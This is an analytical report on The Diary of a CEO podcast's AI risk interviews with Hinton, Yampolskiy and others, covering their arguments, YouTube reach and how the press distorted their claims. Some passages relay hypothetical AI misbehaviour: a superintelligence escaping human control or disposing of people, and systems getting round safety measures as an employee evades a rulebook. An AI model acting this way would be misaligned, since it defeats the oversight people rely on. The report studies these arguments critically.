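# The Diary of a CEO's AI risk episodes: audience reach and influence on public opinion

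## The podcast and its AI episodes

The Diary of a CEO is an interview podcast that the British entrepreneur and investor Steven Bartlett has hosted since September 2017. Most episodes last one to two hours, though some are longer, and Bartlett releases them as audio and as YouTube videos. From June 2023 he interviewed several AI researchers and former technology executives who argued that AI could take most people's jobs or end human life. The show's AI risk episodes are those mainly about extinction, loss of human control or mass job loss. They brought arguments that had mostly circulated among specialists to a large general audience, and newspapers then repeated those arguments. The episodes' effect on public opinion is harder to establish.

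In the show's first five episodes, Bartlett talked about his own experience of running a business, as if reading from a diary. His first guest, in the sixth, was Mark Stringer, the head of a web and design agency. The guests gradually expanded beyond businesspeople to include actors, celebrities and politicians. When James Marriott reviewed the podcast for The Times on 25 May 2023, he still thought "self-help show" was probably the best description of it. By October 2026, Bartlett was interviewing the president of Ukraine.

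A week later Bartlett published *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* (2023), an interview with Mo Gawdat, the former chief business officer of Google's research arm, Google X. In an opening disclaimer, Bartlett told the audience that this was probably the most important episode he had ever recorded and that it might upset them, but that avoiding a bad future had to start with an uncomfortable conversation.

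Bartlett has his own view on the subject and has explained where some of it comes from. In The Diary of a CEO's *I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!* (2025), he told the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton about a lunch with a billionaire friend. The friend said that the head of one of the biggest AI companies privately expected a dystopia without work and did not care about the harm. Bartlett said the story had haunted him and was part of the reason he recorded so many conversations about AI. It is good evidence of Bartlett's own concerns but poor evidence about the company, because it is second-hand and names nobody.

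Most of the main AI risk episodes date from 2025. Gawdat returned that year, and Fortune (2025) had reported his remarks by 6 August. Roman Yampolskiy followed in *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025). Three more episodes then appeared within three weeks, featuring Tristan Harris in *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), Stuart Russell in *2030 Might Be The Point Of No Return!* (2025) and Yoshua Bengio in *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!* (2025).

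| Date | Guest | Standing | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2023 | Mo Gawdat | Former chief business officer, Google X | Nobody will stop AI, and mass job losses are close |
| 16 June 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks | AI may come to surpass people and get rid of them; job losses have already begun |
| Shortly before 6 August 2025 | Mo Gawdat | As above | AI will not create new jobs to replace those it takes |
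| 4 September 2025 | Roman Yampolskiy | Computer science professor and AI safety researcher | Nobody can make superintelligence safe, and nearly all jobs can go |
| 27 November 2025 | Tristan Harris | Former Google design ethicist, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology | A few chief executives are racing towards AGI while privately accepting a risk of extinction |
| 4 December 2025 | Stuart Russell | Professor at Berkeley and author of *Human Compatible* | AGI could replace humans by 2030, and governments will not regulate it before a catastrophe |
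| 18 December 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Pioneer of neural networks, often grouped with Hinton | Sweeping change is about two years away |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans.

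The guests used these words more loosely. In 2023 Gawdat described AGI as one or several machine brains, each massively more intelligent than humans, which is closer to superintelligence. Yampolskiy thought the systems of 2025 might already count as a weak form of AGI. By The Diary Of CEO's *You Only Have 3 Years Left Before This Hits!* (2026), Gawdat believed AGI had arrived. A listener who heard several of these interviews could easily think two speakers disagreed about timing when they were predicting different things.

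### The argument for extinction risk

Hinton told The Diary Of A CEO that people misusing AI accounted for most of the danger and all of the short-term danger: cyberattacks, home-made viruses, corrupted elections and autonomous weapons. But he said he talks mainly about the risk that AI becomes much smarter than people and decides it does not need them. His reason was that so many people doubt this risk is real.

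Hinton expects machines to surpass people because they are digital. A neural network stores what it has learned as connection strengths, numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron influences another. Engineers can run identical copies of a network on different computers, let each copy read a different part of the internet, and then average their connection strengths so that every copy learns from what the others read. Two people can pool knowledge only by talking. Hinton estimated that a sentence contains about 100 bits of information and that people exchange perhaps 10 bits a second in conversation, while the machines exchange trillions. This ratio exaggerates the gap in learning, because a bit of adjustment to a connection is not equivalent to a bit of understanding, but his point about copying still holds. The connection strengths also outlast the hardware, whereas a person's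 knowledge dies with the person. Hinton guessed that superintelligence would arrive in 10 to 20 years, but allowed that it might take 50.

He saw no way to stop a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people, and he thought it pointless to speculate about how it would do so. Safety would therefore depend on its never wanting to. He compared present AI to a tiger cub, which is fine to keep if you can be sure it will never want to kill you when it grows up. His only example of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, a relationship heavily shaped by evolution.

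An AI able to kill people would not necessarily want to. Hinton left the question of motive open, saying nobody knows whether we can build systems that do not want to take over. Yampolskiy's argument, in Sozai's transcript *The AI Safety Expert*, does not require the machine to be hostile. He argued that a superintelligence could bring about an almost infinite range of outcomes, of which people would like only a tiny part, so anyone not in control should expect an outcome they would not like. The strength of this argument depends on whether training reliably steers a system towards the outcomes people would like, and he denied that it does. Developers know how to make AI more capable by adding data and computing power, but in his account they have only patches for safety. He compared these patches to the rules in a company's conduct manual, which a clever enough employee gets round by misbehaving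 in ways no rule yet covers. He said he had spent at least five years trying to solve the problem before concluding that every part of it was impossible.

The last step explains why developers do not wait. In 2023, Gawdat told The Diary Of A CEO that nobody would stop AI, and that the obstacle was mistrust, not technology. An open letter that spring had asked laboratories to pause. According to Gawdat, the head of Google answered that he could not, because his company would suffer if others carried on. Hinton applied the same reasoning to states, saying that China would not slow down if the United States did, and added that European AI rules exempt military uses. Harris made the race his main subject. This step is the easiest to accept, since it requires only that rivals each fear losing. It is also important to the argument, because a control problem that decades of research might solve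 looks far worse if nobody will wait that long.

Hinton often puts the chance that AI wipes people out at 10 to 20%. In the interview, he called that figure "just gut" and said that nobody knows how to estimate such probabilities. It reflects a well-informed person's level of worry rather than a calculation.

### The argument for mass job loss

Hinton thought AI was more like the machines of the Industrial Revolution than like cash machines, the standard example of new technology creating new work, which he raised himself. When cash machines arrived, many bank tellers kept their jobs and did more interesting things. Industrial machines made human muscle nearly worthless in the labour market, so nobody can now earn a living digging ditches by hand, and he expected AI to do the same to what he called mundane intellectual labour. People displaced from manual work could move to intellectual work,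 but if AI can do routine intellectual work in general, it can also do whatever new office jobs appear, and only very skilled people would have something left to move to.

He did not expect office workers to lose their jobs all at once. He gave the example of his niece, who answers letters of complaint for a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes. Now a chatbot drafts the reply and she checks it, which takes five minutes. She can do the work of five people, so the service needs a fifth as many people in her job.

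The arithmetic holds only if the number of letters stays the same, as Hinton knew. He gave healthcare as a counterexample, because if doctors became five times as efficient, people would consume five times as much medicine and no doctor would be out of work. His argument therefore depends on how much demand grows when a service becomes cheaper. He judged that most jobs are not like healthcare, but gave no data. An economist who disagreed with him would start with this question of demand, which can be measured, unlike the probability of extinction.

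Bartlett reinforced his guest's view. He told Hinton that the head of a well-known company had written to him privately about cutting its staff from just over 7,000 to 3,600, with 3,000 expected by the end of the summer. Bartlett said the company was making the cuts because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) could handle 80% of its customer enquiries. He did not name the company, so listeners could not check the claim.

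Yampolskiy went much further than Hinton. In the Sozai transcript he expects AI to be able to do anything that people do on a computer by about 2027, and humanoid robots to be able to do physical work perhaps five years later. He argues that retraining won't help if every job is going. Artists were told to learn to code, then AI learned to code; advisers recommended prompt engineering (wording instructions for AI), then AI became better at that too. He expects the remaining work to be jobs where customers insist on a human, as some people pay extra for handmade goods. But he also said that he was describing what AI would be able to do, and that employers might be slow to use it, just as video phones existed in the 1970s but hardly anyone had one until the iPhone. This fits poorly with his forecast of 99% unemployment, since people may keep their jobs for a good deal longer if employers are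 slow to adopt AI.

Gawdat's position hardened between his visits. In 2023 he expected people to lose their jobs to someone using AI, who could do the work of ten people without it. He wanted governments to tax AI-powered businesses at 98%, partly to slow them down and partly to support the people they displaced. In 2025, as Fortune reported, he dismissed the idea that AI would create new jobs as "100% crap" and said that only the best people in each field would keep working in it, for a while. In his 2026 interview he predicted that 30% of jobs would be gone by 2027. His earlier dates warrant some caution. In 2023 he thought that GPT-5 might be only months away and speculated that it could have an IQ of 1,600, but OpenAI did not release the model until August 2025.

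The arguments about mass unemployment and extinction both assume that AI will match or exceed people across most intellectual work. The unemployment argument also assumes that AI will do what employers tell it, while the extinction argument assumes that it will stop following anyone's instructions. A listener can accept either argument without the other, and Hinton held them with quite different confidence. He called large-scale job displacement definitely more probable than not.

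### Where the guests differed, and who was missing

The guests were all alarmed about AI but agreed on little else. In 2023, Gawdat said that a war between machines and people was possible but "not what I fear at all", because nearer harms such as job losses were only three or four years off. He was rude about people who preach the end of the world. Hinton thought that safety research might be hopeless but might also succeed, and that it would be crazy to go extinct because nobody had tried. Yampolskiy no longer expected it to succeed. Gawdat proposed a tax, while Hinton wanted strong regulation that forces companies to spend on safety and thought ordinary people could do little except press their governments for it. The title of Harris's episode called for protest.

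Although the guests disagreed with one another, none of those in the seven interviews in the table thought the danger was small. Listeners heard sceptics' views second-hand, as when Hinton said that his friend Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, believes people will build AI to be obedient and so stay in charge. Hinton contrasted LeCun with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and called both positions extreme. This made Hinton's own estimate of 10 to 20% look like a sensible middle position, but LeCun was not there to respond.

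Bartlett raised objections with his guests. He asked Hinton about new jobs and the cost of regulation, and asked Yampolskiy for the most persuasive argument against his own position. But an expert can answer such questions in a minute and move on, so they are a weak substitute for an opponent who knows the field. In 2024 the BBC World Service reviewed 23 of the show's health episodes, found potentially harmful claims in 15 of them and criticised Bartlett for leaving guests unchallenged. Several of the AI guests, by contrast, are leading scientists in the field they were discussing, but the format is the same. A partial exception is a debate about AI agents, released on the day Bartlett recorded Hinton's interview, which had several participants, including the chief executive of a company that sells such agents.

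On 4 May 2026, Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, told Bartlett's audience that the AI job apocalypse was marketing hype. Gawdat returned four weeks later with his 30% figure, and on 13 July Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put the chance of disaster at 70%.

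## How many people the episodes reached

The most-watched video on The Diary of a CEO's YouTube channel is an interview with Yampolskiy about AI. It had 24.0 million views by 24 October 2026, according to OutlierKit's *The Diary Of A CEO YouTube channel analysis*, which a marketing-software company generates from public data. An interview titled "ChatGPT Whistleblower", probably the one with Kokotajlo from that July, had 21.0 million. The channel's typical recent video gets about 3.5 million, so these two got six to seven times as many views as usual.

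A view is one counted start of a video. The number of people who watched is smaller than the number of views, because someone who comes back the next day to finish an interview can add a second view. The number who heard the whole argument is smaller still, because a view counts even if the person leaves after a few minutes.

### Views of each episode

Hinton's interview on The Diary Of A CEO (2025) had 9.21 million YouTube views and 208,303 likes in late August 2025, ten weeks after its release. The total must be higher by now, but there is no later dated count. YouTube shows only the current total, so past counts are available only if someone recorded them.

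The only audience figure for Harris's interview comes from an unofficial fan site. Diary of CEO Online's *AI Expert* (2025) gives it about 4.0 million views as of the first half of 2026. That count is a rough guide at best, because the site also gets the interview's length wrong. It lists 98 minutes, while the show's own notes, The Diary Of CEO's *AI Expert* (2025), list 2 hours 23 minutes.

| Interview | YouTube views | Date of count | Compared with a typical video (3.5 million) | Source |
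|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 9.21 million | Late August 2025 | 2.6 times | The Diary Of A CEO |
| Yampolskiy | 24.0 million | 24 October 2026 | 6.9 times | OutlierKit |
| Harris | About 4.0 million | First half of 2026 | 1.1 times | Diary of a CEO Online |
| "ChatGPT Whistleblower" | 21.0 million | 24 October 2026 | 6 times | OutlierKit |

The comparison understates how well Hinton's interview did, because 3.5 million is the typical figure for October 2026 and the channel was much smaller when the interview came out. Its videos averaged about 2 million views in July 2025, which would put his interview at more than four times the average.

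Gawdat's two interviews in the first table have no dated view counts, and neither do Russell's and Bengio's. People tend to record the view counts of hits, so these episodes may well have done worse. At least one of Gawdat's may be an exception. OutlierKit defines a breakout as a video with at least 1.5 times the channel's recent median views, and it lists both Gawdat and Harris among the guests behind the show's breakouts. If that is right, each of them had an interview above roughly 5 million views by October 2026. The same list includes Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry who thinks the technology is oversold, so AI seems to draw viewers to this channel whether or not the guest expects it to be deadly.

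Episodes on other subjects have drawn similar numbers of views. Diary of CEO Online's *The 15 Best Diary of a CEO Episodes* (February 2026) ranks Robert Greene's interview on seduction and power first with 18.4 million views, Jordan Peterson's second with 10.5 million and a geneticist's interview about dieting third with 6.9 million. Hinton's count from August 2025 would already have placed him third, but the list omits both him and Yampolskiy. Greene's and Peterson's interviews had years longer to collect views, but Yampolskiy's passed both in little more than a year.

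### The size of the show

The whole channel grew very fast over the same period. vidIQ's *The Diary Of A CEO YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) recorded 11.2 million subscribers and 844 million views on 15 July 2025. A year later CreatorDB's *Thediaryofaceo* (2026) had 18.5 million subscribers, and by late October 2026 OutlierKit had 20.8 million, with 2.0 billion views. (A lower pair of figures, 19.1 million and 1.69 billion, was still in circulation in December 2026, but it fits the channel's size in about August.)

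More than half of the channel's all-time views came after July 2025, when most of the AI risk episodes appeared. The Yampolskiy, Harris and "ChatGPT Whistleblower" episodes account for 49 million of the nearly 1.2 billion views gained in that time, or about 4%, so their own views explain little of the growth. They may have brought in people who then watched other videos, but view counts don't measure that.

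Subscriber totals are an imperfect guide to audience size. Bartlett said on The Colin & Samir Show, in the episode *How Diary of a CEO became YouTube's #1 Show*, that rewording a ten-second request to subscribe had tripled the number of people who did so, which could happen without the audience growing. According to the channel's own description in July 2025, 64% of viewers did not subscribe.

The largest figure for the show's audience, 50 million monthly listeners at the end of 2024, comes from Forbes. Sozai's *Diary Of A CEO Founder Rejected A $100M Deal To Build Podcast*, a transcript of what appears to be a Forbes video, gives this figure and ranks the show behind only Joe Rogan's among podcasts built around a host. The figure probably counts plays, or adds up the audiences of several platforms and so counts some people more than once. A total of 50 million different people is hard to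 believe, because vidIQ's daily figures add up to only 40 million YouTube views in the 30 days from the release of Hinton's interview, half a year later, and regular viewers would account for several views each. To reach 50 million people, the audio apps would have to supply tens of millions who never watched on YouTube.

Chart rankings avoid this problem because they don't depend on estimates of a show's total audience. Spotify put The Diary of a CEO in its global top five for 2024. In December 2025 Spotify announced that the show had overtaken Rogan's to become its most popular podcast in Britain, and Podcastpedia's *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett* lists it second worldwide for that year. Spotify ranked it second worldwide again for 2026, and sixth in the United States. Spotify's rankings count only listening on its own app, which leaves out YouTube and Apple. Edison Research,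 which surveys listeners about what they play on any platform, ranked the show as the biggest in the UK by May 2024.

These rankings cover everything Bartlett publishes, and most of it has nothing to do with AI. OutlierKit sorted 120 recent videos by subject and put 35 under health and sleep and 20 under AI and technology. Only one of the seven main AI risk interviews had come out when Edison ranked the show first in the UK and when Spotify put it in the global top five. Bartlett had built the audience on other subjects before he interviewed Hinton. The rankings are good evidence that he had a very large platform, but they don't show how many of his regular listeners played the AI episodes.

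### Who was watching

The published audience data gives little evidence on whether these episodes reached ordinary people who do not follow AI, though much of the interest in the episodes comes from the idea that they did.

| | OutlierKit (October 2026) | CreatorDB (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 40% aged 25–34, 25% aged 35–44, 20% aged 18–24, 15% aged 45–54 | Mostly 25–34 |
| Sex | 60% male | Almost evenly split |
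| Country | UK 42%, US 36%, Canada 12%, Australia 10% | US about half |

OutlierKit estimates its percentages from titles, descriptions and the other channels that viewers watch, without access to YouTube's own records. The results look wrong. The shares for its four countries add up to 100%, leaving no viewers in Ireland, India or anywhere else, and its age groups include nobody over 54. CreatorDB's description of the audience is partly AI-written and contradicts itself. One passage puts about half the viewing in the United States, and another says the audience is concentrated in the United Kingdom. The two companies agree that the largest group is aged 25 to 34. Neither measures whether viewers work in technology or what they already thought about AI.

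The range of subjects is better evidence. A show that publishes more about sleep and diet than about technology, and whose viewers also watch Jay Shetty and Mel Robbins, presumably has a general audience. But a single episode can draw a different crowd, because YouTube recommends individual videos. Someone who watches a lot about AI may see Yampolskiy's interview without having heard of Bartlett. That interview has 24 million views against a typical 3.5 million, so many of its viewers were probably not regulars. Some of the extra viewers will have been new to the subject, and others will have clicked because they were already worried about AI.

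### From views to viewing time

The funders of AI safety videos have run into the same difficulty with view counts and have tried to replace them with a measure of time. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, worked on this in 2025 with Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects. Their basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one viewer:

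viewer-minutes = views × length in minutes × average share of the video watched

A video's views and length are public, but only the channel's owner can see what share of it viewers watched. Where creators did not supply this figure, Abramovitch assumed 33%, based on conversations with creators. He had first guessed about 50% for one channel, but its owner told him that 30 to 35% was more realistic and sent him the data.

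A creator who commented on the post thought 33% was far too high for podcasts. On average, viewers watched about 40% of one of his 12-minute videos, but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. This makes sense because a viewer who stops after ten minutes has seen most of a short video but very little of a long interview.

Hinton's interview ran for about 90 minutes and had 9.21 million views in the August 2025 count. If everyone had watched to the end, that would be 829 million viewer-minutes. The two assumptions give:

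- at 33%, 274 million viewer-minutes, or about 4.6 million hours
- at 12%, 99 million viewer-minutes, or about 1.7 million hours

The average view lasts 30 minutes in the first case and 11 in the second. Neither percentage comes from The Diary of a CEO, whose own figure could be unusually high or unusually low. Bartlett told The Colin & Samir Show that his team shows episodes to thousands of test viewers before release, tracks their eye movements and cuts the parts where attention drops, which should keep people watching. But the team also tests titles and thumbnails to get as many clicks as possible. Matt Lakajev, who runs a business for online creators, told the trade publication Mediaweek that he thinks the show's increasingly alarming packaging works by triggering an instinctive search for danger (Lee, 2026). People who click for that reason may not stay for a 90-minute discussion of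 neural networks.

The average also doesn't show how viewing time was distributed across the audience. At an average of 12%, total viewing time equals 1.1 million complete viewings. That could mean about a million people watched the whole episode and the rest left at once, or that nearly everyone watched roughly the first ten minutes. In the second case, most of the audience would have missed Hinton's discussion of joblessness, which starts about 40 minutes in.

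Even the lower estimate is large compared with the viewing time of channels that exist to explain AI risk. Abramovitch estimated, also using the 33% figure, that Robert Miles's videos had drawn about 31.6 million viewer-minutes over about ten years. Miles was the first name most people gave him when he asked about AI safety on YouTube. The estimates for Hinton's one interview are three to nine times as high. The gap is narrower for AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Its film about a scenario called AI 2027 had 8.9 million views and, according to the channel's own data, 1.4 million hours of viewing by the end of 2025. A specialist film can therefore match one of Bartlett's popular episodes in views and, if the 12% figure is about right, come close in hours.

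Abramovitch also calculated that a 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl, which cost $8 million and reached about 120 million Americans, bought roughly 60 million viewer-minutes. Hinton's interview, which took him an afternoon, drew more viewer-minutes on either assumption.

Time spent is still a crude measure of influence, and Abramovitch multiplies it by three numbers. The first is the quality of the audience, set at 1 for a random person and higher for people with more influence or resources. The second is fidelity, meaning how well a video conveys an important message compared with Miles's average video. If one minute of Miles's average video is worth two minutes of another video, the other video scores 0.5. The third is alignment, which ranges from 1 for exactly the message the evaluator wants to spread to −1 for its opposite.

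These numbers can easily matter more than the dispute over 12% and 33%. If a funder scores Hinton's viewers at 1, his fidelity at 0.5 and his message at 0.5, the 274 million viewer-minutes shrink to 68 million. Another funder, who thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms, could score the message below zero and count every extra minute as a loss. The method makes an evaluator's judgements explicit, which is useful when comparing grants, but the adjusted total reflects the evaluator's values as much as the audience.

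Paid promotion can also inflate view counts. The creator who objected to the 33% said that some AI safety podcasts buy views through advertising, and that a low rate of likes reveals this, such as 50 likes on 20,000 views (0.25%). Hinton's interview had a like rate of 2.3%, so bought views probably account for little of its total.

All of these figures leave out people who listened outside YouTube. There could be many of them, since the podcast ranks second in the world on Spotify. The host of Cognitive Revolution, a much smaller AI interview show, told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from audio than from video. If the same were true of Bartlett's show, the YouTube hours would be less than half of the total.

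Short extracts add more plays. The show's separate clips channel had 138 million views across 992 videos on all subjects in June 2025, according to vidIQ's *The Diary Of A CEO Clips* (2025). In May 2026 the podcast feed carried a 37-minute extract from Yampolskiy's interview about which jobs AI might replace, The Diary Of A CEO's *Most Replayed Moment* (2026). Someone who heard only that extract would have heard his forecast about work but little of his argument that nobody can control a superintelligence.

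## How the press carried the warnings

Many people who never played one of these episodes read about it in the news. This is called press amplification, and a claim can change when news outlets repeat it. Hinton's advice to train as a plumber and Yampolskiy's forecast of 99% unemployment are both easy to follow from interview to headline. The evidence here is a sample of eleven articles, so it shows how some reporters handled the claims, but not how much coverage there was or how many people read it.

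### Hinton's advice to become a plumber

Hinton recommended plumbing more than once. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Bartlett asked what career advice he would give people in a world of superintelligence. Hinton replied that AI would take a long time to match people at physical manipulation, so in the meantime "a good bet would be to be a plumber". Bartlett added that this would hold until humanoid robots arrived. Near the end, he asked what Hinton would tell his own children to do about job losses. Hinton said they had enough money because he had worked at Google for ten years, but if they had none, he would tell them to train as plumbers.

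Hinton meant this advice to hold only for a limited period. A few minutes before Hinton first mentioned plumbers, Bartlett had asked him what would be left for people once machines had replaced intelligence as well as muscle. Hinton said that some kinds of creativity might last for a while, but that the whole idea of superintelligence was that "nothing remains". By his account, plumbers could lose their work too, but later than paralegals.

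The remark was in print the same day. *AI Is Going to 'Replace Everybody' in Several Fields* (Shibu, 2025), in the business magazine Entrepreneur, quoted it accurately, including the part about AI needing a long time to catch up. NDTV's *Geoffrey Hinton, Godfather of AI, Warns* also quoted it accurately and said that such jobs might be safe "at least for now". Both articles added figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire on falling graduate recruitment at big technology companies. Those figures support Hinton's worry about office work, but neither article quoted an economist or anyone else on whether he was right.

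Two days after the episode came out, the Indian news site Storyboard18 credited Hinton with saying in the interview that machines are good at thinking, "not at fixing pipes". The line does not appear in the transcript, and it slightly misstates his view, since he expected machines to get better at physical work eventually.

Fortune focused on a different remark. On 17 June, Burleigh (2025) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe* that Hinton had predicted one industry, healthcare, would be safe. She did not mention plumbers. Hinton had brought up healthcare only as an example of a service that people want more of as it gets cheaper. He didn't say it was the only such industry, or that everyone in it was safe. Burleigh left out his main example of a shrinking job, his niece's work answering complaints, which was in a health service.

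Her article was the only one of the five about Hinton to include an opposing view. She cited Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who says that people will lose their jobs to colleagues who use AI, not to AI itself. She wrote that Hinton found this too optimistic. But when Bartlett put the same claim to him, Hinton agreed and added that it would mean far fewer people in many jobs.

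Fortune was still using the podcast interview seven months later. On 12 January 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2026) repeated Hinton's lines about doctors and called healthcare "the one industry that will be safe", presenting an example from the podcast as if it were a forecast about a whole industry. The article was an updated version of one from September 2025, built mainly around Hinton's interview with the Financial Times.

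### Yampolskiy's 99%

Yampolskiy distinguished between what AI could do and what employers would adopt, comparing AI to video phones, which spread slowly. But his forecast did not keep them separate. He said that all physical labour "can" be automated in five years, which is a claim about technology, and then that unemployment would reach 99%, which also depends on what employers do. His date was also ambiguous. He expected AGI by 2027 and said humanoid robots were about five years behind, which could mean 2030, counting from the interview, or 2032, counting from the arrival of AGI. The show's title used 2030, and so did most of the press.

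Entrepreneur again published on the day of the episode. Shibu (2025), in *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed*, left out the video phones and wrote that Yampolskiy's predictions matched those of two other experts, Hinton and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. But Amodei's forecast, as Shibu reported it, was for unemployment of up to 20%, far below Yampolskiy's 99%.

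Five days later in Fortune, *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over* (Burleigh, 2025) clearly distinguished Amodei's 20% from Yampolskiy's 99%, but its headline was less careful. Yampolskiy had said it was "not even a question if it's possible", which expresses certainty about the possibility. His next sentence, about how soon people would be fired, partly supports the headline. The headline also presented 80 hours a week of free time as a benefit. Yampolskiy had raised 60 to 80 spare hours as a problem, asking what people would do for meaning and who would pay for them.

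LADbible, a British news and entertainment site, got three articles out of the interview:

- On 4 September, Nair (2025), in *AI expert reveals the only jobs that will still exist in 2030*, reported the 99% and ended with the video phones. This was the only one of the six articles about Yampolskiy to include that caveat, and a reader had to get to the last lines to find it.
- On 5 September, Nair (2025), in *AI expert issues worrying prediction for 2045*, said Yampolskiy had claimed that the world could pass the singularity by 2045. The singularity is the point at which progress becomes too fast for people to follow. In the interview he credited that date to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Nair also wrote that AGI might come within five years, having written the day before that Yampolskiy expected it in two.
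- On 7 October, Harker (2025), in *Expert warns 'only five jobs' will remain unaffected by AI by 2030*, listed five kinds of work that could survive.

Harker's list shows how a claim can grow. The episode's title referred to five jobs, but Yampolskiy never listed five. He described work that customers prefer a human to do, such as handmade goods and accountancy for rich, old-fashioned clients. He also said that each person knows best what it is like to be themselves, which Harker turned into a case for counsellors. To reach five, Harker added two jobs that Yampolskiy had not named as surviving, regulating AI and explaining it to others.

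Northeast Herald, an Indian news site, then presented the five as Yampolskiy's own answer to a question. Its headline also moved the 99% forecast to 2027, although the article itself kept 2027 for AGI and gave five years for physical work. The article quotes Yampolskiy as saying of the singularity, "Apparently, though, we might already be there", which is almost exactly what Nair wrote in LADbible to introduce a quotation. At least part of the article therefore came from LADbible's coverage.

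| Article about Yampolskiy | Date | Says adoption may lag? | Other forecasters mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shibu, Entrepreneur | 4 September 2025 | No | Hinton, Amodei |
| Nair, LADbible | 4 September 2025 | Yes, at the end | None |
| Nair, LADbible | 5 September 2025 | No | None |
| Burleigh, Fortune | 9 September 2025 | No | Amodei, Vinod Khosla, Bill Gates, Huang, Elon Musk |
| Harker, LADbible | 7 October 2025 | No | None |
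| Northeast Herald | Undated | No | None |

None of these articles quotes anyone the reporter asked to assess the forecast. They take the other forecasters' views from remarks made elsewhere, and most of those forecasters run or invest in technology companies. An economist could have told readers how long earlier technologies took to spread through workplaces, which is the question raised by Yampolskiy's example of video phones.

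Ten of the eleven articles led with jobs, and Nair's second led with the singularity. NDTV and Ma mentioned the risk of extinction further down. NDTV wrote that Hinton feared an existential threat within 30 years, but he gave no such date in this interview. Harker used the word "extinction" to describe the job market. He and Northeast Herald each gave a sentence to Yampolskiy's doubts about controlling AI, but none of the six articles about Yampolskiy explained why he has those doubts.

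The guests had given extinction much more time. According to the chapter list in The Diary Of A CEO's notes, Yampolskiy's interview turned in its third minute to how to stop AI from killing everyone, and after 37 minutes to the most likely cause of extinction. Most of the quotations about work seem to come from roughly the 10th minute to the 29th. Hinton said that extinction was the AI risk he mainly talked about. Reporters had practical reasons to focus on jobs. Most readers have jobs, and "become a plumber" is advice they can act on. Hinton also gave reporters some encouragement by naming joblessness when Bartlett asked for the biggest threat to human happiness.

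### How the show packaged the episodes

Some of the exaggeration began with the show. Its team titled Hinton's interview *I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!*, as though quoting him. He makes neither claim in the transcript. He described warning people as his mission now, and said he was slow to see a danger that others had recognised 20 years earlier. He closed by saying there is "still a chance" of developing AI that will not want to take over. When Bartlett asked if he was hopeful, he said he was agnostic. He came closest to the title when he said that nobody would slow AI down and that nobody could stop a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people.

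The episode's description gave a "real 20% chance" of human extinction. Hinton's gut estimate was 10 to 20%. He did say the risk was real, but the description applied "real" to the higher figure and left out the lower one.

The notes for Yampolskiy's episode went further, opening with "WARNING" and stating flatly that AI "will take 99% of jobs". They also raised the prospect of a third world war and offered an explanation of why superintelligence could trigger a global collapse by 2027, the year he expected AGI. Northeast Herald's headline later linked the same year to mass unemployment.

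His interview has appeared under at least three titles. The podcast feed used the one about the only five jobs left in 2030, and added a claim of proof that we live in a simulation. The title on Sozai's transcript begins with "The AI Safety Expert". When The Diary Of A CEO reissued part of the interview in May 2026, it used a new title that advertised predictions for the next 20 years and included the question *Will It Really Take All Jobs?* That question is closer to what he said than the original title was, because it allows for his point about slow adoption.

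Bartlett has been open about testing titles. He told The Colin & Samir Show that he has a "failure team", which he rewards for running experiments whether or not they succeed. On another podcast, Hot Smart Rich, he said that adding an exclamation mark to a title had raised the share of people who clicked by 0.2%, according to the news story *'The Diary of a CEO' host Steven Bartlett explains*. He sees the show's growth as an accumulation of such small gains.

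According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a creator can test up to three titles on a video, and YouTube then shows everyone the one that produced the most watch time. This gives some protection against titles that attract people who leave at once, but it does not reward accuracy. A title that promises a list of five jobs could do well because people keep watching for the list, even if the video never provides it.

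Matt Lakajev, the adviser to online creators who criticised the show's alarming packaging, thinks endless testing of this kind always ends in "World War III or porn", because those seize people's attention (Lee, 2026, *From credibility to clickbait*). His example was an interview about geopolitics, in which he thought the packaging promised a world war that the guest did not announce. The gap he describes is much like the one between Hinton's title and his closing message, although Lakajev was not discussing the AI episodes. That gap matters for the show's influence because far more people see a title than play the video.

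### Whether Bartlett challenges his guests

A more serious criticism is that Bartlett lets guests make doubtful claims without questioning them. The best evidence comes from the BBC's *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast*, which reviewed 23 health episodes released between April and November 2024. Four medical experts helped check the 15 episodes that contained potentially harmful claims, and those episodes averaged 14 harmful claims each. The BBC counted a claim as harmful if following its advice could damage someone's health.

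One guest, Thomas Seyfried, promoted a ketogenic diet as a treatment for cancer and said that radiotherapy and chemotherapy extended patients' lives by only a month or two. Bartlett did not react. Another guest, Aseem Malhotra, said that Covid vaccines did more harm than good. Bartlett later defended airing such views, saying that "the truth is usually somewhere in the middle". He did not break the broadcasting regulator's rules on accuracy and impartiality, because they do not cover British podcasts.

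A spokesperson for Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, replied that the show features a range of voices, "not just those Steven and the DOAC team necessarily agree with". The company also said that it researched guests thoroughly and offered them freedom of expression, and that the BBC had examined only a limited proportion of nearly 400 guests. The point about the BBC's sample is fair, since the findings apply only to the health episodes. The point about the range of voices does not address the complaint, because a host who disagrees with a guest can still fail to let the audience know that the evidence is against the guest.

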